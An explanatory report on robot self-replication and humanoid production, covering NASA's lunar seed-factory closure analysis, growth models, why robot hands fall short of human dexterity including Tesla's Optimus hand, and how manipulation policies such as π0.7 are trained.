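# Robots Building Robots: Dexterity, Humanoid Production and How Fast Robots Could Multiply

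## What would count as robots building robots

A humanoid robot has two arms and a roughly human body plan, on legs or wheels, and is meant to work in places built for people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 of them in 2025. Most buyers wanted them for research or publicity, because few of today's humanoids can do much useful work. A later model that could do most manual jobs could also do the manual jobs in a robot factory. Unlike cars or washing machines, robots could then help increase their own numbers.

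Manipulation means moving, holding, joining or changing objects by contact, and it makes up most of the handwork in a factory. The end effector is the device at the end of a robot's arm that touches the work, such as a suction cup, a two-fingered gripper, or a hand with jointed fingers. An actuator is the motor, gearing and electronics that move a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so the gearing usually includes a reducer, a set of precision gears that lowers the speed and increases the force. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid. A robot that can assemble another robot but cannot cut these gears still depends on others to make them.

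The phrase "robots building robots" hides this dependence. In its weakest sense it is already true, since robot arms help to make other robots. It was also used as a headline about the plant that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in September 2026. Robots there assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, according to *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Роботы делают роботов* (Mixnews, 2026) notes that people still work at the plant and that the company has not disclosed the robots' share of the labour. In its strongest sense, the phrase describes an industry that expands without any people working in it.

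### From self-copying automata to a lunar factory

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on machines that reproduce. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes his two main models. In the earlier one, a machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts with a memory tape that holds its instructions. It picks up parts one at a time, adds those the tape calls for to the growing copy, and throws the rest back. It then copies its tape onto the offspring's blank tape and switches the offspring on. Because the machine uses the tape both as instructions and as an object to copy, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This answers an old objection that a machine containing a full description of itself would also need a description of that description, and so on forever.

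Von Neumann thought this model was too informal to convince a sceptic, so he turned to one he could treat rigorously. It was a checkerboard of identical cells, each in one of 29 states and influenced only by its four neighbours. He used it to show that self-reproduction is logically possible, because a pattern of cells can act as a general-purpose computer and construct any machine that the available parts allow, including itself.

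He also noticed that reproduction becomes trivial if the supplied parts are complex enough. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that "duplicates" itself just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. At the other extreme, a designer who tries to account for every atom will never finish. A claim that robots are making robots therefore means little unless we know what parts and materials the factory receives.

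The NASA team met at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980 to try to turn the idea into an engineering design. It proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract metals and other elements, a fabrication section would make parts, and assembly robots would join the parts into new machines, all under an expanding roof of solar cells. If the seed made 100 tons of its own components in each working year, the system would double every year after one year of setup, and would be 512 times its original size by the end of the tenth working year. The team chose the one-year doubling time as a working assumption and called its numbers crude, so the calculation shows how compounding works but isn't evidence of how fast a real factory could copy itself.

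The team's development programme is more useful for judging present claims. In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts, and the duplicate must then do the same, a step the team called the Fertility Test. Phase B adds other useful products. In Phase C, the robot receives only ingots, bars and sheets, and must make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts. Phase D starts with ore and soil. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than Phases A and B, and Phase D to be the hardest.

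### Closure

The later phases are hard because they require what NASA's team named closure. A system has closure if it can supply everything needed to make another like itself. The team divided this into matter, energy and information. The system must be able to make and handle all its materials and parts, power the work, and control it. For each part, a designer has to ask whether the system can make it at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. Filling a gap usually means adding a machine, whose own parts may open further gaps. The process ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to produce it.

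Partial closure is much easier to achieve than full closure. Studies of space manufacturing that the team reviewed estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure was achievable for particular products. The remaining parts, which the team called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The team also calculated that a lunar factory could obtain more than 90 per cent of its raw material by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. Obtaining all of it would require 45 kilograms of soil for the team's simplest design, which used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a factory with the material needs of United States industry.

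A high percentage by weight can therefore mislead. Chips and bearings weigh little, but a humanoid cannot move without them. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) applies the test separately to each class of part, because surplus steel cannot make up for missing actuators or electronics. If an industry makes 96 per cent of a robot's mass but buys every chip, it can grow no faster than its chip supply once it has used up the chip makers' spare capacity. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a stricter standard for 100 per cent closure, requiring the factory to make all of its own components and every tool needed to make them.

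NASA's team observed that the industrial economy already has closure if people are included, since the world's workers and machines together make all the world's machines. On Earth, unlike on the Moon, a humanoid manufacturer can buy steel, chips and electricity like any other company, so the gap to close is human labour. The relevant figure is what share of the labour, parts, machines, materials and energy behind each robot comes from the robot-run system itself. But manufacturers cannot yet buy everything they need, and robots cannot staff suppliers that do not exist. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Elon Musk told analysts "there is no existing supply chain" for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus.

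### Four levels of the claim

With closure in hand, the loose phrase separates into four claims that an observer could check.

| Level | What robots do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robots help | Some tasks in a robot factory | The rest of the factory's work, and nearly everything at its suppliers |
| 2. Robots assemble | All final assembly, that is, putting finished parts together into working robots | Making the parts, machines, materials and buildings |
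| 3. Robots staff the supply chain | All physical labour, including that behind parts, machines and buildings | Design, planning, purchasing and supervision |
| 4. The system grows without people | All of that, and the thinking as well | Nothing on which growth depends |

How much robots help build other robots can be measured by the share of working hours they have taken over from people. A video of a humanoid carrying boxes past half-built humanoids does not show that share. Full robotic assembly, which corresponds to NASA's Phase A, would be a real feat of manipulation because cables, connectors and small screws are awkward to handle. But the robots would still depend on human workers to supply the parts, like the machine von Neumann imagined building copies of itself from a sea of parts.

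Staffing the whole supply chain with robots is a far larger step. Robots would have to work in the foundry, the gear-cutting shop and the chip plant, make the machines used in all three, and put up the buildings. People could still direct the work. NASA's team described such an arrangement for the Moon, with on-site computers handling routine operations and people supervising. Growth without people requires AI to take over the supervision too, including decisions about what to build next and where.

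Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot in real time, complicates the count at every level. A remote operator is still doing the work, so their hours should be counted as human labour even when a robot's hand turns the screw. The shape of the machine matters much less. A job that a person used to do has gone to machines whether a humanoid, a fixed arm or an automatic lathe now does it.

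### A network that replicates

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a set of factories is more likely to reproduce as a whole than individual robots are to replicate themselves, which they probably will not do. Many kinds of machine in these factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Humanoids might do much of the work at first, because most equipment suits human bodies, and more efficient shapes might then replace them.

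Robots are only one part of the lunar designs. In NASA's seed, the fixed and mobile robots that assemble and repair machines would weigh 4 to 5 tons, out of an estimated total of 63 to 146 tons. The solar roof would weigh 22 tons and the chemical plant at least 15. A later lunar design, reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, has five subsystems, including general-purpose robots, a refinery, a parts factory and a solar power plant.

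Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, put the distinction into mathematics. They count only working humanoids general enough to pass as individual units, and leave out industrial arms, vehicles and software. Growth is "Direct" when people and conventional factories make the robots. In the simplest case, output then does not depend on how many robots already exist. Growth is "Replicative" when existing robots contribute to making new ones, through the whole robot-operated network. Write A for the number of robots, r for the number of new robots that each one accounts for in a year, and δ for the fraction that wears out or becomes obsolete in a year. Leaving aside the terms by which the authors let r change as the stock grows, the robot-made part of the stock grows as

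dA/dt = (r − δ)A.

The stock sustains its own growth when r exceeds δ. For robots that last ten years on average, δ is 0.1, so each robot has to account for more than one tenth of a new robot a year.

That is a low bar, and a stock that clears it can still grow slowly. With r at 0.13, the stock grows by 3 per cent a year and takes about 23 years to double. To double every year, r would have to be about 0.8. Nobody has measured r, as Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge, and they treat the replicative channel as hypothetical. They also count only humanoids, so their measure could miss an industry run mostly by robot arms and carts that reproduced itself while the humanoid count barely moved.

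### Why AI forecasters ask

AI forecasters came to this subject from software, and many of them expect AI to take over cognitive work before physical work. Forethought gives several reasons. The most important cognitive tasks, above all AI research, are narrower than the full range of manual work. Documents and screen recordings show how people do these tasks, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Purely digital work also avoids the practical difficulties of working with physical objects. And once a developer has trained a capable system, it can run millions of copies at once, while even a perfect humanoid design would need years of manufacturing to reach millions of units.

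If the order holds, machine intelligence would be plentiful while physical labour was scarce. AI could make human workers more productive for a time by directing them, but the number of workers would limit the gain, and further growth in physical output would depend on robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a humanoid that earns back its price in less than six months. Buyers would want as many as they could get, so the supply would be limited by how fast factories could build them. Forethought tentatively estimates that a fully automated industry would take around a year to double for the first time. The subject has had little study for its importance. Davidson and MacAskill estimate in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that it receives about 1 per cent of the attention given to runaway progress in software.

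The argument's first step is open to doubt because nobody has yet seen cognitive work fully automated while people still did the manual work. If robot skill improved alongside software, the shortage of manual labour would be brief. Factories also need ore, energy, land and permits, which would take time to secure even if every worker were a robot.

### What has to be estimated

A forecast of robot growth needs to account for which tasks robots can do, how fast they work compared with a person, and how often someone has to step in. It also needs the hours of labour behind each robot, both at the assembly plant and throughout its supply chain, because those hours determine how much robots could save by taking over a given task. The supply of parts limits output whether people or robots do the assembling, and reducers are a likely bottleneck. New factories take months or years to build and equip,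 and robots can shorten that time only if they are good at construction and at installing machines.

These can be used to calculate a doubling time, which may refer to yearly output or to the stock of robots in use. The two can differ widely. If a new factory makes 10,000 robots a year and none wear out, there will be 10,000 in use after the first year and 20,000 after the second, so the stock doubles in the second year while yearly output stays the same.

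## Why robot hands fall short of human hands

Most factory tasks that robots cannot yet do require hands. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. These arms can carry a part to the same point in the air all day, but they have difficulty once the part touches something.

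### What happens at contact

A small error in position does little harm in open air, but against a solid object it produces force. Suppose a robot's arm, its gripper and the part it is holding flex by a combined one millimetre for every 50 newtons. If the robot aims half a millimetre too deep, the part presses on the object with 25 newtons, about the weight of a 2.5-kilogram bag. A softer arm would press less hard but place the part less accurately.

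Contacts also change from moment to moment. Two surfaces can be apart, touching without sliding, or sliding, and the same finger movement has a different effect in each case. Five fingertips on one object allow 3⁵, or 243, combinations, not counting contacts between the object and the table. Someone rolling a screw between finger and thumb passes through several of these combinations in a second, and the equations that describe the motion change each time.

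Friction determines whether a contact sticks or slides. To a first approximation, a surface resists a sideways force of up to μN before it slips, where N is the force pressing the surfaces together and μ is the coefficient of friction. To lift an object of weight W, two fingers must each press with at least W/(2μ). For a part weighing 2 newtons (about 200 grams), each finger must press with 2 newtons if μ is 0.5. If a film of oil lowers μ to 0.1, each must press with 10 newtons, which might crack a thin plastic housing. A camera cannot measure μ directly, but a hand can feel when its grip is close to failing, because the edge of the contact patch starts to slide while the middle still holds, which sets off small vibrations.

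A hand also blocks the view of what it is handling. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* gives the example of reaching into a packed gym bag for one shirt, which people can identify by its texture, shape and resistance without taking anything out to look at it. A worker in a robot factory relies on touch in the same way when reaching behind a motor to find a socket.

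Soft objects are also hard for robots to handle. Six numbers describe where a rigid block is and how it is turned, but a cable can bend anywhere along its length, so no short list of numbers describes it fully. Pulling one end may free the other or tighten a knot. Simulators model soft materials badly. Scientific American lists friction and squishy materials among the details that make a task easy in simulation and hard in reality.

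Finally, many parts fit together with gaps too small for a camera to see. If an image 2,000 pixels wide covers half a metre of workbench, each pixel covers a quarter of a millimetre, while the gap around a small plug may be a tenth of a millimetre. A camera closer to the work sees finer detail, but the robot's fingers are then more likely to block its view.

### Pushing a connector home

All of these problems meet in a job that a humanoid's assembly requires many times over: plugging a cable into a circuit board.

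| Moment | What the robot must sense | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the plug | How the plug lies between the fingers, and whether it is slipping | A grip firm enough to hold the plug without bending its latch |
| Carrying it to the socket | The plug's angle and the pull of the cable behind it | Position and angle, while the cable's pull keeps changing |
| First touch | A light force and its direction | A quick stop, then a change from steering by position to steering by force |
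| Finding the opening | Small changes in force as the plug slides over the rim | Light, steady pressure during a sideways search |
| Sliding in | Sideways and twisting forces that warn of a jam | The plug's angle, with some freedom for it to shift |
| Pushing home | Rising resistance, then a sudden drop as the latch clicks | Enough force to seat the plug, and a stop before the board bends |
| Letting go | Whether the plug stays put under a gentle tug | The opening of the fingers, without dragging the cable |

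Pushing harder does not always help. Suppose that the plug has gone in to a depth L, and the robot pushes with force F along a line that misses the plug's centre by a distance e. The push twists the plug until it presses on the socket at two points, one on each side, with a force N at each. These forces balance the twist when NL = Fe. Friction at the two points resists the push with 2μN, which equals 2μFe/L. The plug moves only if F is greater than that. F then cancels from both sides and leaves the condition

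e < L/2μ.

If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.3 and the plug is 1 millimetre in, the push must pass within about 1.7 millimetres of the centre. At a depth of 0.2 millimetres, it must pass within about a third of a millimetre. If the push is further off-centre, the plug stays stuck however hard the robot pushes, for the same reason a drawer sticks when someone pushes on one corner. People rarely notice this because their soft fingertips let the plug straighten itself, and they wiggle it when it catches.

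### Moravec's paradox

Fitting a plug seems easier to people than proving a theorem, but for computers it has been harder. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988), observing that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract reasoning for only a tiny fraction of that time. The older skills are therefore highly refined, and people use them without noticing the effort.

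The order in which machines have mastered skills only partly fits Moravec's theory that older skills are harder to automate. Animals walked long before any of them used tools, yet robots that perform parkour still cannot wash dishes. Animals could also see long before people could write, but neural networks were labelling photographs well in the 2010s, before they wrote fluently or, as Binder notes, produced original proofs on open mathematical problems. A defender of Moravec can fairly reply that labelling photographs is a small part of seeing, and that a rehearsed routine on a flat floor is a small part of walking. But the same reply is available whenever a machine masters an old skill, which makes the theory hard to test.

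The roboticist Rodney Brooks offers a different explanation in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture, store and transmit them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has developed comparable technology for touch. This explains the order of events better than evolutionary age does, and it is less discouraging for robot makers, since they could build better touch sensors. But it does not easily explain why robots can already do some tasks without touch. Binder cites robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

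### What human fingers feel

Brooks bases his argument on how much a human hand senses. Citing 1979 work by Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden, he says the hand's hairless skin has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip and far fewer elsewhere. The four types of receptor differ in whether they respond to steady pressure or mainly to change, and in whether they cover a tiny patch of skin or a much larger one.

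The nerve endings respond to different things. Merkel cell complexes respond to gentle indentation, which helps people tell shapes and textures apart. Meissner corpuscles detect the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Pacinian corpuscles, deeper in the skin, respond to vibrations from further away, and Ruffini endings respond to stretching of the skin. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons detect length and tension. People also judge what an object is made of by looking at it, predict the force they will need, and adjust quickly if they are wrong.

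Two videos from Johansson's laboratory show what happens when part of this is missing. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match from the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. When she gets hold of a match, she fumbles to turn it the right way. She does light it, but the whole task takes about four times as long.

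Only her fingertips were numb. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, so she had more information than a robot that relies on cameras alone. Brooks concludes that humanoids will need a sense of touch beyond anything yet built in a laboratory, so he doubts that they can learn dexterity from videos. But this was one person doing one task, and she did finish it. She had also spent a lifetime lighting matches with feeling in her fingertips and only minutes without it, so the fourfold delay probably overstates how much slower she would be after practice.

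Engineers also can't infer how many sensors a robot needs from the number of receptors. In the connector example, most of the useful signals after first touch are forces and twists on the whole plug, which a single force sensor in the wrist can measure. Fingertip sensors matter more while the robot picks up the plug and turns it in its grip. The woman with the match also lost most of her time picking it up and turning it.

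### Fitting strength into a small space

Designers of human-like robot fingers have to trade off size, force, speed, heat and wear. To press with 20 newtons, a fingertip 8 centimetres from the knuckle needs a torque, or turning force, of 1.6 newton-metres at the knuckle. As a rule of thumb, a motor's torque is proportional to its volume, so a motor half as long and half as wide produces about one eighth as much. A motor small enough to fit inside a finger is therefore weak.

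A 100-to-1 reducer can make up for the motor's low torque, but the joint then turns at a hundredth of the motor's speed, and the small gear teeth have to withstand every knock to the finger. Friction in the gears also masks light touches, so the motor's current is a poor measure of the force on the fingertip.

Heat limits how long a robot hand can grip an object. A motor that grips without moving does no mechanical work, so all the electricity it draws turns into heat. Torque rises in proportion to the current, but heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the grip force quadruples the heat. A soft skin improves the grip, but it traps heat and wears down.

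Many designers put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, as human forearm muscles do with tendons. This makes room for larger motors and keeps the fingers slim. But a cable that runs 1 centimetre from the knuckle's axis must pull with 160 newtons to supply those 1.6 newton-metres, and it loses tension to friction wherever it bends. A bend of θ radians reduces the tension to e^(−μθ) of its original value, where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ at 0.1, a right-angled bend reduces the pull by about 15 per cent. Turning the wrist changes this angle and therefore the force at the fingertip, even if the motor pulls equally hard.

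| Type of hand | Where the motors are | Main advantages | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel-jaw gripper | In the body of the gripper | Few moving parts, strong, simple to control | Cannot turn an object within its grip |
| Tendon-driven hand | In the forearm | Slim, light fingers and room for larger motors | Cables stretch, rub and wear, and wrist movements disturb the fingers |
| Hand with motors inside | In the palm and fingers | Short path from motor to joint, and a hand that can come off in one piece | Weak motors, trapped heat, and extra weight at the end of the arm |

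Factories have so far chosen simple robot hands. Parallel-jaw grippers, which have two fingers that move together and apart, date from the mid-1960s, and Brooks says they remain the dominant robot hand. One German supplier, Schunk, sells over 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are also common, especially in packing and shipping. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers over the decades, but Brooks says nobody has made one that is strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. He wrote this in 2025, and he has a commercial interest because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

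### Tesla's attempt

Tesla is trying to mass-produce a jointed hand for Optimus. Elon Musk has said the hand is most of the engineering difficulty of the whole robot, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus V3 hand and arm details revealed in new patents*. Tesla's patents, filed in October 2024, cover a tendon-driven hand with its actuators in the forearm. Three cables run to each finger, which can move in four independent ways (degrees of freedom). The wrist adds two more. Inside the wrist, the cables change from a side-by-side stack to a vertical one, which reduces stretch, friction and how much wrist movements tug on the fingers.

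A cable can only pull. Even if springs return the finger, three cables can control at most three of its four movements independently, so at least one must follow the others or yield to whatever the finger touches. This can be useful, because a yielding finger will wrap around an object without exact control.

The number of actuators is less clear. Denain and Rivière give roughly 50 per hand. Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed*, a blog post, gives 25 for each forearm and hand (23 for the hand and two for the wrist), or 50 per robot. Most likely, 50 is the total for both arms. But the blog's count is not a Tesla specification, and it doesn't follow from the design that Teslarati describes, since three cables for each of five fingers would make 15. A million robots a year would need 50 million of these actuators if 50 is the total per robot, and 100 million if it is the number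 per hand.

Basenor also reports that the new hand has 22 degrees of freedom, twice as many as its predecessor. Musk says the human hand has 27 or 28. Tesla is most of the way to that number, but it doesn't measure how precisely or quickly the joints move, or how long they last.

Musk's statements show how hard it has been to judge Tesla's progress from outside. In mid-2025 he said that Tesla was "struggling" to finalise the hand and forearm, and on an earnings call he described the engineering as "incredibly difficult", as Teslarati reported. By early 2026 he said that Tesla had overcome the hardest problems, including human-level dexterity. In September 2026 The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Tesla had raised production roughly tenfold but was still struggling to make the robots reliably, partly because of their hands.

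KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine* summarises that report, which Tesla has not confirmed. The hands and forearms contain more than 100 small parts, including screws, that workers still have to fit by hand. Automated equipment struggles to align some components precisely enough, and some new robots need rework as soon as they come off the line. The touch sensors have also been unreliable. Tesla has reportedly designed a replaceable glove containing the sensors, for a version of the robot due in 2027, so that a sensor failure doesn't require replacing the hand. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, adds that the robots now in production are not the version Tesla intends to sell, which must first meet stricter durability standards.

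On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, an Optimus engineer again said the hand was one of the hardest parts of the hardware, along with custom gears whose reliability was still in doubt. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. He said the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and unlike human skin they cannot heal. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk also wanted to make sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use. According to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, executives said on the same call that most of the robot's other electromechanical design was settling.

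Public measurements of how long jointed hands last under factory loads are scarce, and Musk's month is a failure he wants to avoid, not a test result. A hand that closes once every ten seconds for 16 hours a day closes about 170,000 times in a month and 2.1 million times in a year. A useful lifetime figure would state the number of cycles, the load, and how much grip or feeling the hand could lose before the tester counted it as worn out. The load matters because a hand that lasts a million cycles empty may wear out much sooner when holding a power tool.

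### Split hooks and remote hands

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that this focus on hands is mistaken because hardware is not the bottleneck. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch, and robot hands are already better than those. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through machines. Binder reasons that if people can do skilled work through crude hardware, good enough AI could do the same work with similar hardware. Scientific American likewise attributes the scarcity of general-purpose robots to their lack of physical intuition rather than a lack of hardware.

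The split hook is strong evidence that skilled work does not always need five fingers and thousands of touch receptors, but it is weaker evidence that a robot could do such work with a simple gripper. Someone with a hook can still feel the pull of the cable and the pressure of the socket on the arm, and often has a natural hand for the finer half of the job. Binder himself says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. A slow machine was acceptable in a reactor or on the seabed because the work would otherwise often not have been done, but a factory can hire someone instead.

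Slowness may matter less than wear. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of one $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of the worker's speed, the slowdown in the match video, it would take about 24 weeks, which most factory owners would still consider excellent. But a robot that wore out after 30 days would have done at most $21,600 worth of work, even at full human speed, and would never earn back its price. Binder's argument about split hooks doesn't address wear, because split hooks are durable due to their simplicity, and the jointed hands meant to replace human ones are more complex.

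Brooks and Binder also have different jobs in mind. Brooks judges humanoids by their makers' promise that they will do existing jobs without any change to the work. He cites challenges his colleague Benjie Holson devised from tasks any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. By that standard, he expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Binder expects factories to change the work. They could bolt tools directly onto a robot's arm, so it wouldn't need fingers to hold them.

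Brooks describes a similar change in shipping, where soft packages and suction cups developed together because the cups grab soft packages so easily. A humanoid manufacturer has even more freedom, since it designs the product its robots would assemble. It could give every plug a wider, funnel-shaped opening and replace small screws with clips. Tesla's 100 small hand parts suggest that the hand would be the hardest piece to redesign this way, because it has so little room inside.

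### Using teleoperation as a test

Teleoperation can show whether a robot's failure comes from its hardware or its control. A skilled person remotely controls the robot on a task that its own software cannot do. If the person succeeds, the hardware was good enough and the software was at fault. The time the person takes also shows that the hardware can do the task at least that fast, and perhaps faster with better control.

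An operator's failure is harder to interpret, because the link between person and robot may be to blame. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, says that with the usual equipment operators cannot feel the forces at the robot's wrist or what its fingers touch, and can do little more with the fingers than open and close them. Judging from videos, he guessed in 2025 that robots trained on demonstrations given this way were accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is at least 100 times too coarse for a plug with a gap of a tenth of a millimetre. If an operator fails to insert the plug with this equipment, that shows only that the hand and the link together are inadequate.

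A better link between the operator and the robot hand would make the test more informative. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose paper on it won the best-paper award at a robotics workshop in 2025. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to their own, about 10 centimetres away. Moving their fingers moves the robot's fingers, and they feel some of the resistance at its joints. Touch sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record contact during the task. The operator's own arm moves the robot hand, so there is no remote arm to add errors.

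The published evidence doesn't fully compare robot hands with human hands. Binder's examples show that people can do skilled work through machines, but they don't include error rates or completion times, so they don't show how much speed is lost. The match videos give times, but for a human hand. To separate the causes of the slowdown, an experimenter would need to time the same people on the same task with their bare hands, with a robot's gripper held like a tool, and with the whole robot under remote control. The difference between bare hands and the hand-held gripper would show how much the gripper slows people down, and any further slowdown would come from the arm and the remote link. The robot could then attempt the task using its own software. If it did worse than the remote operator, the problem would be control, which better training might fix without any change to the hand.

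## How robots are taught to handle objects

For most of the history of industrial robots, engineers wrote out each position an arm should pass through. This works when every part arrives in the same place, but fails with a towel or a cable, which lies differently every time. Developers of general-purpose robots therefore train a policy, a function that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. The policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs resemble good examples.

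### Copying demonstrations

Most training begins with imitation. A person teleoperates the robot through the task while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, described the usual practice in 2025 as having someone repeat a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, then training a network to mimic the recordings.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent model from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes software for other firms' robots. They write the training objective, in slightly simplified form, as

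maximise E[log π(a | o, C)].

Here a is the next stretch of movement in a recording, o is what the robot has recently sensed, and C is the context, such as an instruction to fold a shirt. The policy π gives each possible movement a probability, and E is the average over all the recordings. Training adjusts the policy to make the demonstrators' movements as likely as possible.

The formula doesn't measure whether the robot finishes the task, so a policy can match nearly every recorded movement and still let go of a plug too soon. Skilled demonstrators also seldom make serious mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one, and the policy's small errors compound.

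Suppose a robot chooses a movement 50 times a second, and each choice has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking it somewhere the demonstrations do not cover. In a ten-second task it makes 500 choices. If it always recovered at once, it would make an average of one such mistake every two attempts. If it never recovered, it would go astray in 39 per cent of attempts and spend an average of more than two of the ten seconds off course. Doubling the length of the task would more than triple the time spent off course.

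One remedy is to predict less often. π0.7 predicts a "chunk" of 50 movements, carries out the first 15 or 25, and then predicts again, so ten seconds of work takes 20 to 34 predictions instead of 500. But the robot then follows a plan based on old images for up to half a second, which is a long time when a plug is touching its socket. Computing each chunk also takes time, so Ai and colleagues simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training to make each new chunk join smoothly onto the movement under way.

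A second remedy is to record recoveries. A person watches the robot work, takes over when it starts to fail, and steers it back. Training on these interventions gives the policy examples of the situations its own mistakes lead to.

### From images and words to movement

People do the same task in different ways. If one demonstrator reaches around the left of a cup and another around the right, a network that learns the average will reach straight into the cup. Flow matching avoids this by teaching the network to turn random numbers into one plausible movement. During training, a computer mixes a demonstrated movement a with random numbers z:

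x = (1 − s)z + sa,

where s runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, it starts with fresh random numbers and follows the network's directions in a few steps, five in the case of π0.7. Some starting numbers lead to the left of the cup and others to the right, but few lead to the middle. Diffusion, an older method that removes noise little by little, has much the same effect.

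The policy also has to connect words with what the cameras show. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually build it from a vision-language model, which has already learned from the web what a spoon or a fridge looks like. π0.7 has about 5 billion adjustable numbers. Roughly 4 billion belong to a vision-language model that began as Google's Gemma 3, and the other 860 million form an "action expert" that produces the movements.

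Other developers divide the work in similar ways, which lets a slow model reason without delaying the robot's movements. Figure's Helix, announced in February 2025, combines a large model that interprets the scene several times a second with a small one that sends joint commands 200 times a second. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, has one model that plans a task in words and another that carries out each step.

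Physical Intelligence announced in April 2025 that its π0.5 model could clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never seen. Before producing movements, the model put intermediate steps, such as opening the fridge door, into words. π0.7 adds pictures, generated by a separate model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A picture can show how to grip the fridge handle, which the words leave out.

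π0.7 also trains on labels for the speed and quality of each recording and for any mistakes in it. These allow developers to use clumsy and failed attempts, because the robot's operators can later ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry by training on the best 30 per cent of their recordings, then the best 50 and 80 per cent, and finally all of them. With labels, performance kept improving as worse recordings came in. Without labels, more data could make the robot worse. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the company credits this training recipe, more than the network's design, for the results.

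### Practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues point out in *π∗0.6* (2025) that a policy trained only to imitate can at best match its demonstrators. To do better, they used reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries a task and training favours the actions that led to success. Starting from random movements would take far too long and break things, so their model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

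A successful attempt at folding a shirt contains thousands of movements, some of them bad, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. Amin and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate from the scene how much longer the robot needs to finish. In five seconds of work, the estimate should fall by five seconds. If it falls from 40 seconds to 30, the robot is five seconds ahead of expectation, and this difference is called the advantage. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises from 40 to 50 in those five seconds, the advantage is minus 15 seconds.

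The policy then trains on all the attempts, with each movement labeled according to whether its advantage was good or bad. Even bad movements are informative if they are labeled correctly. When the robot is working, the policy produces movements that fit the "good" label. The cycle can then repeat with new attempts, while people judge the outcomes and sometimes correct mistakes.

On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The remaining failure rate depends on the initial one, so a robot that had failed one time in five would still fail one time in ten after its failures were halved.

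A model can also learn from another model's practice. Ai and colleagues included recordings of π∗0.6's attempts in the training data for π0.7. Without extra training for any single task, π0.7 matched the separate specialist models on the espresso, box and laundry tasks, and was faster on the last two. Every robot that can run the same model can use what one of them has learned.

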